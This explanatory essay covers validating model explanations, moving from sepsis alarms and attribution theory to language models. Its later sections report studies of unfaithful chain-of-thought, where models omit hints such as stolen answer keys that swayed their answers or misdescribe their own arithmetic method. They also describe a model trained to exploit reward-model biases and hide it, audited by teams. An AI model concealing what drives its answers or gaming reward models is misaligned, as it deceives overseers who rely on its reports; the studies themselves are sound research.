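Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want models that raise an alarm before doctors recognise the condition. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00, a doctor orders a blood culture at 9:30 and antibiotics at 9:45, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:30. A model that raises an alarm at 10:00 because of the two orders has used only past data, and its alarm comes half an hour before the recorded diagnosis. However, the alarm gives the doctor no new information, because it is based on orders the doctor placed after already suspecting an infection.

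The orders are legitimate evidence in a forecast of who will meet the criteria, but a shortcut in an alarm that should go off before a doctor suspects the condition. Attributions can show that a model relies on the orders. Yang and colleagues caution that feature importance can't show how much of the accuracy comes from clinical judgement. A more direct approach is to discard all predictions made after the first order and measure accuracy again.

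*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a widely used model from Epic Systems, a medical record software company. The model's inputs included antibiotics. Of 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of those, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

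| Predictions included | AUC, Epic model | AUC, model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The last row suggests that the Epic model gave no useful warning before doctors acted. Its reliance on orders may account for only 0.06 of the 0.15 drop from 0.62, because the model without orders also lost 0.09. Earlier predictions are based on less data. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria.

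An AUC reliably worse than guessing is also odd, but the way patients were scored may explain it. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, and Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest one. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, or about 15 scores, while the others stayed for 86 hours, or about 258. If the whole stay counted for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to reach a high score. If scores were random and independent, a patient with sepsis would have a higher maximum than a patient without it only about 5% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be much smaller, but it could lower a useless model's AUC to slightly below 0.5.

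Epic has since released a second version, which does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
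| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay without sepsis, in days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that moving the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the AUC by at most 0.03. The new version of the model therefore doesn't depend much on those orders, although its inputs still include medication and procedures.

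These AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.47 for the first version. The 2026 study included everyone who visited an emergency department, many of whom presumably had minor problems that are easy to distinguish from sepsis. The AUC was highest at the two systems where patients without sepsis typically left within about five hours. But the improvement is real, because the new version beat the old one on the same patients at every site, both before patients met the criteria and before the first order.

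The evaluation still depends partly on clinical judgement. The 2026 study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom no doctor suspected could not count as a case. The alarms were also live and may have prompted some of the orders. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect less likely, because the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old version and the rate of sepsis didn't change. A doctor may also suspect sepsis well before the first order. Yang and colleagues point out that suspicion can lead staff to take extra physiological measurements, which a model could then use.

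The recorded start of sepsis can be late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians surveyed on eight real cases would have started antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the patient met the same formal definition. An alarm four hours before the recorded start could therefore come three hours too late to help. In the Michigan records, doctors typically ordered antibiotics only 55 minutes before the criteria were met. The survey cases may have been unusually clear, or clinicians may act later in practice than their survey answers suggest.

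Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether a model notices a patient's decline before doctors respond. Independent reviewers would see only what was in the record at successive times and judge whether the decline was already recognisable. Suppose they say no at 6:00 and yes at 8:00, and the doctors' first order comes at 11:00. An alarm at 9:00 would be two hours ahead of the doctors. An alarm at 5:00 would be a forecast, because the decline was not yet recognisable, and one at 7:00 could be either. Doctors must not see the alarms during the test, because an alarm at 9:00 could lead to an order at 9:15.

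## Correct models that break the rule and wrong models that keep it

A true rule about timing can lead an analyst to reject the better of two models, even when the attributions are exact, because an input can improve a prediction without containing any information about the outcome. The rule can also lead the analyst to accept a model that relies on the wrong input, when that model gets the same attributions as a sound one.

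### Subtracting the drift

Suppose a scalp electrode records the brain's response to a flash of light. The strength of the response, $y$, varies from trial to trial. The recording also contains a slow electrical drift, $n$, unrelated to the flash. A model receives the voltage after the flash, $x_1=y+n$, and the voltage just before it, $x_2=n$, and must estimate $y$. Let $y$ and $n$ be independent, each with mean zero and variance one.

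The best predictor is $x_1-x_2$, which equals $y$ and makes no error. Without $x_2$, the best linear predictor is $x_1/2$, and its mean squared error is

$$E\Big[\Big(y-\frac{y+n}{2}\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}=0.5$$

On its own, $x_2$ is useless. In a trial with a response of 1 and a drift of −2, the voltage is $x_2 = −2$ before the flash and $x_1 = −1$ after it. Then $x_1 - x_2$ gives the correct response of 1, whereas $x_1/2$ gives −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

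For the better model in this trial, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give −1 for the voltage after the flash and 2 for the voltage before it when the baseline is zero. The input with the larger score is unrelated to $y$. A response cannot precede its stimulus, so an analyst might require a good model to ignore the voltage before the flash. That rule would reject the perfect model and accept the one with an error of 0.5.

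The voltage before the flash is therefore a suppressor variable. The model also fails the usual follow-up tests, because it does use $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and shuffling $x_2$ between trials increases the mean squared error from 0 to 2, which is worse than always predicting the average.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, trace the problem to the difference between forward and backward models. A forward model describes how the brain produces the recording. In this example, a response of 1 adds 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. A backward model recovers the response from the recording, and its weights are 1 and −1. Attributions describe these weights, which can differ greatly from the forward model's numbers, the ones that physiology constrains. In another of their examples,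 only one of two channels contains information about the class, but the best classifier gives the other channel twice as much weight. Using both channels raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

Unlike networks that diagnose a disease from an X-ray, which infer a cause from its effect, networks that forecast weather or convection predict effects from causes. An analyst can therefore compare the forecasting networks' sensitivities directly with physical ones. Suppressors can still appear in forecasts if the inputs are noisy, as when older planetary positions compensated for rounding.

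### Telling a suppressor from a shortcut

For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing the weights with the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the electrode example, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which matches the physiology. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with more popular ones by deriving their scores for a two-input classifier. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, permutation tests and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to the suppressor. With the settings used in one of the paper's figures, the suppressor's weight is about 1% larger than the informative input's. (The paper's printed formula for integrated gradients is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score is also nonzero.) The covariance method gives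 the suppressor a score of zero, as do a few others that use the correlations in the data.

The covariance method can also give false alarms. If a hospital marker appears mostly on X-rays of sick patients, the output of a network that uses only the lungs will correlate with the marker, because both correlate with the disease. The method would then wrongly indicate that the network uses the marker. A law check is meant to find the inputs a model uses, which this method can't distinguish from inputs that are merely related to the prediction.

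In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) define a *statistical association property*, which a method has if it gives nonzero scores only to inputs that are statistically related to the true outcome. Popular methods lack this property, so the researchers argue that people can't straightforwardly use them to validate a model against expert knowledge. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may need age to judge whether a reading is unusual. A reviewer who knew that age doesn't affect the disease would wrongly object to the model's use of age.

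An attribution alone therefore isn't enough, but an analyst can sometimes get the missing information easily by checking whether the suspicious input predicts the outcome by itself. The source tag on the horse photographs did, so it could serve as a shortcut, while the drift before a flash doesn't. This test isn't conclusive, because some inputs carry real information only in combination with others, and an input can be partly a shortcut and partly a suppressor.

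Another test is to change the source of the suspicious signal instead of a single input. A real drift would raise both voltages, and adding 1 to both leaves $x_1-x_2$ unchanged. A model that used the voltage before the flash as a shortcut would usually change its output. This test requires knowing how the drift affects the recording.

It is unclear how often suppressors cause false alarms in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows in simulations that many explanation methods assign importance to them, but notes that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

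### When the cause has a perfect copy

A shortcut can pass a check because it lies in the right part of an image, as the chest drains did, or because it always accompanies the real evidence. Let $c$ be 1 if an X-ray shows a sign of disease and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if it has a hospital marker and 0 otherwise. If the marker appears on exactly the images that show the sign, models that compute $c$, $s$ or $c\times s$ make identical predictions. The table gives the scores for an image with both the sign and the marker.

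| Model | Integrated gradients, baseline with neither | Integrated gradients, baseline with only the marker | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | sign 1, marker 0 | sign 1, marker 0 | equal shares |
| $s$ | sign 0, marker 1 | sign 0, marker 0 | equal shares |
| $c\times s$ | sign ½, marker ½ | sign 1, marker 0 | equal shares |

An analyst might create the second baseline by editing the disease out of the image and leaving the marker in place. The marker then has the same value in the baseline and the image, so it can't receive credit. The model $c\times s$ gets a perfect explanation, although the model would miss every patient whose image lacked the marker.

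Conditional Shapley values estimate a missing input from the known ones instead of taking it from a baseline. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing them, this avoids the implausible mixtures of inputs that can make the ordinary version misleading. But if the marker always accompanies the sign, knowing either one determines the prediction, so they share the credit equally whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) likewise found, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, that some versions credit inputs that the model never refers to. The sound model would therefore fail a rule against using the marker, as would the other two.

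Intervention works better here than it did for the suppressor. Removing the marker from a diseased patient's image changes the output of $s$ and $c\times s$ from 1 to 0 but leaves the output of $c$ at 1. The altered image is one of the implausible combinations that conditional values avoid, and only such combinations can distinguish the three models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the models $c$ and $s$ are equally accurate, but a faithful ranking puts the sign first for one and the marker first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

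The size of the arbitrary preference depends on the type of model. For boosted decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two inputs' attributions, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho=0.9$, one input would get about five times as much credit as the other. The paper adds a correction factor to this formula to fit its experiments. For the lasso, a regression method that tends to drop redundant inputs, the ratio is infinite.

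*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends scoring groups of inputs when scores for individual inputs can't represent the model. This avoids arbitrarily dividing credit between correlated inputs. Group scores suit a law about a whole region, such as the lungs. But if the sign and the marker are in the same group, the group's score can't show which of them the model uses.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

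Models can reach similar accuracy in different ways even when their inputs aren't perfect copies of each other, which real inputs rarely are. In *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, Li, Wang and Barnard (2024) trained three models to predict a property of simulated palladium, gold and platinum nanoparticles. A random forest and a set of boosted trees each explained 74% of the variance, and a neural network explained 75%. The two tree-based models ranked the inputs similarly by importance, but the network's ranking was notably different. Permutation tests, SHAP and integrated gradients also gave conflicting results for some inputs when applied to the same network.

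The differences between the models may come partly from the ranking methods, because the team apparently used connection weights for the network and other measures for the trees. All three models also left about a quarter of the variance unexplained, so they may have learned different parts of the relationship.

In a second case, the team trained four models to predict which of 1,513 compounds inhibit BACE-1, a human enzyme. Their AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.89. The team examined two molecules closely. The boosted trees were right about both, another model was wrong about one, and the random forest and the neural network were wrong about both. The same molecular fragment counted towards inhibition in some models and against it in others. A chemist who knew the fragment's true effect could use that knowledge to choose between models with similar AUCs.

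The third case shows how a loose expectation can fit different explanations. The team examined a network that predicts bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression. Iridium and platinum had high individual scores, which fits their strong atomic bonds. Potassium and chlorine had low individual scores but mattered more in pairs, which the team attributed to their role in forming compounds. Both explanations are reasonable, but the team gave them after seeing the scores and didn't say which elements would have counted as a failure.

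Li and colleagues suggest training many accurate models and then selecting those that best match scientists' expectations. This could produce better models, but the match would no longer be independent evidence for them. The selected models would need a new test, preferably on data where the candidates make different predictions.

### When attributions reverse a correct direction

A model is *monotonic* in an input if its output never falls when that input rises, but its attributions may not behave the same way. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) and *Explaining Risks* (2025) examine which properties of a monotonic model an attribution method preserves.

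Conditional Shapley values can give an input a negative score even when increasing it always raises the model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as $a+0.1b$, where $a$ is blood pressure and $b$ is salt intake, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that doctors have told patients with high blood pressure to eat less salt, so $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of −0.8. For a patient with average blood pressure and a salt intake one standard deviation above average, the scores are 0.4 for blood pressure and −0.3 for salt, assuming that the average of one input changes linearly with the other. Salt gets a negative score because high salt intake usually indicates low blood pressure in this population, so a check on the sign would wrongly reject the model.

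The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ from the beginning of this reference illustrates a different problem with integrated gradients. Suppose it describes the growth of a plant limited by whichever is scarcer, water or nitrogen. With 1 unit of water and 3 of nitrogen, growth is 1, and integrated gradients attributes all of it to water. With 4 units of water, growth rises to 3, but water's score falls from 1 to 0 because nitrogen is now the limit. An analyst who expected water's score to rise with its contribution would record a failure. Water's baseline Shapley value, by contrast, rises from ½ to 1½. *Explaining Risks* proves that this method preserves such increases for a single input, though not in comparisons between two different inputs.

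Testing the law on the model avoids both problems. One can raise salt or water while holding the other input fixed and see whether the output ever falls.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, for a model that sums a separate function of each input, each input gets the same score as it would from its own function alone.

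The theorem concerns someone who uses an input's score to decide how the model responds to changes near a particular case. Let $D$ be the lowest detection rate over all models that have the fault in question, and $A$ the highest false-alarm rate over all models that don't. Then, for any decision rule based on the scores,

$$D\le A$$

Random guessing achieves $D=A$, so the scores offer no guarantee of doing better.

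If a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1, completeness fixes the score at $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the values of $f$ in between. The constant function 0 and the function $x^2-x$ therefore both score 0, although the second has a slope of 1 at $x=1$. The score can even have the wrong sign, as with $0.75x^2-x$, where the score is −0.25 but the slope at $x=1$ is 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a simple family of random functions. (As printed, that result lacks a condition. It fails if the baseline is the single value 0.8, for example, but holds if the baseline averages zero.)

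The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. The second is that the models under consideration include functions that behave in any specified way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks can represent such functions, but training might rarely produce them. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained networks resemble it.

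The team therefore tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tried to predict the effect from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they do not directly show how well attributions would predict the effect of changing a whole hospital tag.

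These results affect some law checks more than others. They don't apply to derivatives when the changes are sufficiently small, so the comparisons with adjoints still stand. With exact integrated gradients or baseline Shapley values, a nonzero score still proves that the model uses the input, though not necessarily near the case being explained. Checks of sign are the least reliable, because a law about direction usually concerns what happens when an input changes from its present value.

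Some later work avoids the theorem by dropping at least one of its conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear, since only the differences between its scores matter. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make it reliable, because a method that assigned random scores would fall outside it too.

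*Sum-of-Parts* objects that the theorem depends on complicated functions, which we would expect simple scores to misrepresent. This objection is only partly fair, because although the set of possible models has to be rich, the individual counterexamples can be as simple as $x^2-x$.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by evaluating it many times near the case. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changes of up to 5% in ten inputs can move the output by 1%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and 50 pixels would require more than $10^{20}$. This guarantee covers every combination of changes. An analyst who already suspects a particular marker can test it by removing it, which takes far fewer evaluations, and attributions can still help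 find markers to test.

### A signal that nobody knew about

All these errors can occur even when the law is complete. When it is incomplete, the check can also flag a correct model that relies on real evidence experts don't know about. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no difference between male and female retinas that would make this possible.

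If they had applied their knowledge strictly, they would have treated the network like the ones that "predicted" beer drinking from knee X-rays, where the label alone was evidence of a shortcut. An undiscovered signal is more plausible for sex, which affects tissues throughout the body, than for abstaining from beer, which is unlikely to leave a visible trace in a knee. That judgement is also a domain law, but much weaker than an equation.

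A check on location would have given a different result. The retinal heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, all parts of the eye where the sexes could really differ. But the heatmaps didn't show what differed there, and they couldn't exclude a shortcut that affects the whole photograph, such as a difference in image processing between clinics that treat different proportions of men and women.

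Haufe, Wilming and colleagues warn that experts may reject a correct explanation because it rests on a pattern that people haven't yet discovered. If the model were accurate at new clinics, a shortcut would be less likely, especially if each clinic photographed men and women with the same equipment. A measurable feature of the retina that differs between the sexes and changes the prediction when edited would be stronger evidence. Until then, a failed check means that either the model or the experts' knowledge needs investigation. Checking a model against the Charney conjecture is difficult for a related reason, because scientists disagree about how well this proposed law holds near the equator.

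### From a faithful explanation to a claim about nature

If attributions can reveal unknown signals, scientists may want to use them to learn how nature works. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this. Reliability compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither comparison includes the structure of the phenomenon, so making both perfect would still not reveal that structure. By structure they mean the causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation of the phenomenon. (Counterfactual claims are about what would happen if something were different.)

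The electrode example supports them. The model $x_1-x_2$ makes no errors and its attributions are exact, but anyone who read them as facts about the brain would conclude that the response begins before the flash. To avoid that mistake, the reader has to know that the drift affects both voltages.

Oh and Jin's argument seems too strong when applied to counterfactual claims in a forward model. Suppose a network correctly predicted how a convecting fluid would evolve from every possible starting state, including states that never occur naturally. Its exact derivatives would then show how warming any point would change the later temperature elsewhere. The network might calculate this differently from how the fluid moves heat, so Oh and Jin are right about mechanism, but the counterfactual claim would be true whatever the network's internal design.

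They could reply that this conclusion still uses outside knowledge, namely that the inputs are the complete starting state and that the starting state causes the later one. That is correct, but this knowledge is much less than a theory of convection. Agreement on naturally occurring states alone would not be enough, as the four convection networks showed.

Oh and Jin also consider models designed to allow only computations that follow a known causal structure. A faithful explanation of such a model may describe nature correctly, but they point out that it only repeats the structure the modeller supplied. Such designs also carry a practical risk. In the electrode example, a designer who believed that the voltage before the flash was irrelevant could build a model without that input. Its explanations would satisfy the rule perfectly, but its error would be 0.5 instead of 0.

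*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a more favourable view, arguing that all scientific models simplify and that an imperfect explanation can still provide insight if researchers know its limits and validate it. Oh and Jin also accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses when outside evidence supports them, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. On either view, the retinal heatmaps would be a good reason to measure the optic discs and blood vessels of men and women, and those measurements would be needed to establish whether the difference is real.

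## Language models and other settings without laws

The equations of a convecting fluid provide a reference that is independent of the network. They determine the sign and size of each input's effect, and each input has a fixed meaning, such as the temperature at one point. The fluid's average state is a natural baseline, and physicists know the conditions under which the equations hold. Many of the scientific cases lacked one of these advantages. For example, nobody knows what a neutral chest X-ray would look like. Most other uses of machine learning lack several.

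| | Convecting fluid | Text classification | Hiring and credit | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reference | Equations | Other people's labels | Partial: repayment records, managers' ratings | Usually none |
| Fixed meaning of inputs | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Expected effect | Sign and size | Depends on context | Sometimes a sign | Usually neither |
| Natural baseline | Average state | None | Depends on the comparison | None |
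| Known range of validity | Yes | No | No | No |

### Reviews, loans and open questions

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The word "bad" usually counts against a film, but in "not bad at all" it is part of a favourable phrase, so an analyst can't require its score to always be negative. Choosing a baseline is also hard, because deleting "not" reverses the meaning and deleting every word doesn't leave a neutral review. The labels come from readers' judgement, and there is no separate process, like the spread of a disease in a lung, that could show the readers are wrong.

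In a credit model, income means the same thing for every applicant, and we would expect a higher income to make default less likely. This can fail in the same way as the expectation about asthma. Suppose a bank lends to people on low incomes only if a relative guarantees the loan, and 3% of them default, compared with 5% of people on middle incomes. If the records omit the guarantees, an accurate model will predict a lower risk of default for low incomes than for middle incomes. The bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In hiring, even the outcome being predicted is often a judgement, such as a manager's rating.

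Many countries forbid lenders and employers to use characteristics such as race or sex in their decisions. Such a statute is independent of the model, but it restricts what a model may use and doesn't describe what affects repayment. A model that violates the statute may still describe the records accurately.

An open-ended answer doesn't provide a single number to explain. An analyst could explain the probability of the first word, of a whole sentence, or of some property, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor, and each choice can give the inputs different scores. The model's earlier words also become inputs for later ones, and high scores for those earlier words don't explain why the model wrote them.

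### Expectation in place of a law

Without a law, analysts usually ask people which inputs ought to matter. Suppose annotators highlight words such as "moving" and "dull" in the film reviews, but the classifier relies on the "7/10" at the end. The rating is good evidence if the aim is to sort reviews that have ratings, but a shortcut if the aim is to sort reviews without them. No fact about the film can settle whether the classifier should use it. Researchers who misjudged whether ATP would leave an emptied binding site could discover their mistake by running a simulation, but annotators can only check their judgments against those of other annotators. Comparing attributions with annotators' highlights therefore measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

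Language models make this problem worse because they can write their own explanations. Developers often have a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. This is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning, and it often improves the answer. Since models learn from human writing, the steps tend to look like what a person would expect, whether or not they led to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers that mention the technique in their abstracts. They found that 217 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model works, for instance to diagnose its errors or argue that it is safe. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. (A language model classified the papers, so the counts are approximate.)

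### Arithmetic fixes the answer but not the method

Arithmetic is an intermediate case. The sum of 36 and 59 is 95, and raising either number by 1 must raise the sum by 1. A model that always adds correctly will pass any check of its answers, whatever method it uses.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, computes this sum. Some components estimate that the result is near 92. Others work like a memorised lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Barez and colleagues point out that this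 account leaves out the lookup table.

The school method also gives 95, so correct sums, however many, could not show that the account was false. The researchers had to intervene inside the model, and arithmetic helped them interpret the result. The model uses the same table to complete the year in some journal citations, and in one it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" component with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

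Other models add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by a method resembling the movement of a clock hand. For example, on a dial marked 0 to 9, moving nine marks forward from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

A model's mistakes can reveal its method when its correct answers don't. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to choose the first digit before it writes the later ones. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that the models tested look only one digit ahead. In 345 + 257, the hundreds add up to 5 and the tens to 9, so the first digit is 5 or 6 depending on the ones. The ones are two places away, so looking one digit ahead isn't enough. Two random digits add up to 9 only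 10% of the time. With four numbers, as much as 3 can carry over from the column below, so looking one digit ahead is inconclusive whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. The models failed where this method should fail, and an intervention on their internal components also supported the explanation.

Arithmetic also lets an analyst construct tests for rare cases. In 55555 + 44445, a carry passes through every digit. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that such cases make up 0.002% of five-digit sums. (I get 0.0045% for random digits, because the last pair must add up to at least ten and each of the other four pairs to exactly nine.) A test of 1,000 random sums would probably include none, but an analyst can easily write one and work out the right answer. The developer of a review classifier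 doesn't know which rare reviews would expose a fault.

A proof checker extends this certainty to whole arguments. Programs such as Lean confirm that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The result is the same whether a model found the proof by careful deduction, by recalling a similar one or by trying thousands of steps at random. Mathematicians can accept the theorem in each case, provided the formal statement means what they intended. A loan decision or a diagnosis can't be checked this way, so confidence in the next decision depends on the process behind it.

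### Hints that the written reasoning should mention

When nobody knows why a model gives an answer, researchers can supply a reason and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

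In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of several hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the answer switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, and in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases for individual models. A second procedure accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as sufficient and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

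| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, first procedure | Acknowledged, second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

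The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate under the first procedure and the highest under the second. Reasoning that mentions the professor, claims to work out the answer independently and then agrees with the professor would pass the second procedure but might fail the first. The results for DeepSeek-R1 vary just as much. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that it described a cue's influence 59% of the time, while Young's two procedures give 74.8% and 94.8%. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the Anthropic study, and the model may have changed between the studies. A single percentage therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge.

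Some answers may also have switched by chance. In another condition, Young added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, which gives a model little reason to choose it, but 186 of 5,976 answers still switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also accidental, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. For the stolen answer key, the same correction raises the rate only from 79.4% to 84%.

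A more serious limit is that Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, but wrong reasons are hardest to notice when the answer is correct. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It may have solved some puzzles without needing the hint, but the difference suggests that written reasoning is least informative when a shortcut leads to the right answer.

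Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be an accurate but incomplete summary. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the written steps. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but an incomplete account that omits the shortcut doesn't help someone looking for wrong reasons.

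Suppose 20% of a model's answers depend on some improper influence. If the influence appears in the reasoning for 70% of those answers, an answer whose reasoning includes no such influence still has a 7% chance of depending on one. If the rate is 25%, the chance is 16%. These figures assume that natural influences appear in the reasoning as often as planted hints do, which nobody has established. The test also can't identify a natural influence, because it checks only for the hint the researchers inserted.

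### Changes that should not matter

Language does have one kind of rule that resembles a domain law. Changes that preserve a question's meaning shouldn't change the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' written explanations never mentioned the position.

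If a change to a question really is irrelevant and the model's answers shift by more than chance, the model depends on something it shouldn't. But analysts can misjudge what is irrelevant. Reordering the options can change what "all of the above" refers to, and changing a name can change which pronoun is correct.

Passing an invariance test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a credit model rejects everyone from a certain district. It would pass a test that changes only the applicants' names. A test would expose the fault only if someone thought to change the district, and even then people would have to decide whether the district is a legitimate sign of risk. Unlike tests that use planted hints, invariance tests can find wrong reasons that arise naturally, but only among the changes that somebody thinks to try.

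### Audits of models with a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a whole objective in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The model began to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits.

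Several teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. The test favoured searching the data, because some of the documents explicitly described the planted biases. A wrong reason that a model picks up in ordinary training may come from a weak pattern across millions of documents, none of which mentions it.

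Another approach is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Developers usually have the earlier version, but the comparison won't reveal a wrong reason that was already present in it.

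### Translating internal activity into text

A newer method needs neither a suspected shortcut nor an earlier version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. One turns the activations at a single point in a text into a short description, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description. The team measured success by

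$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

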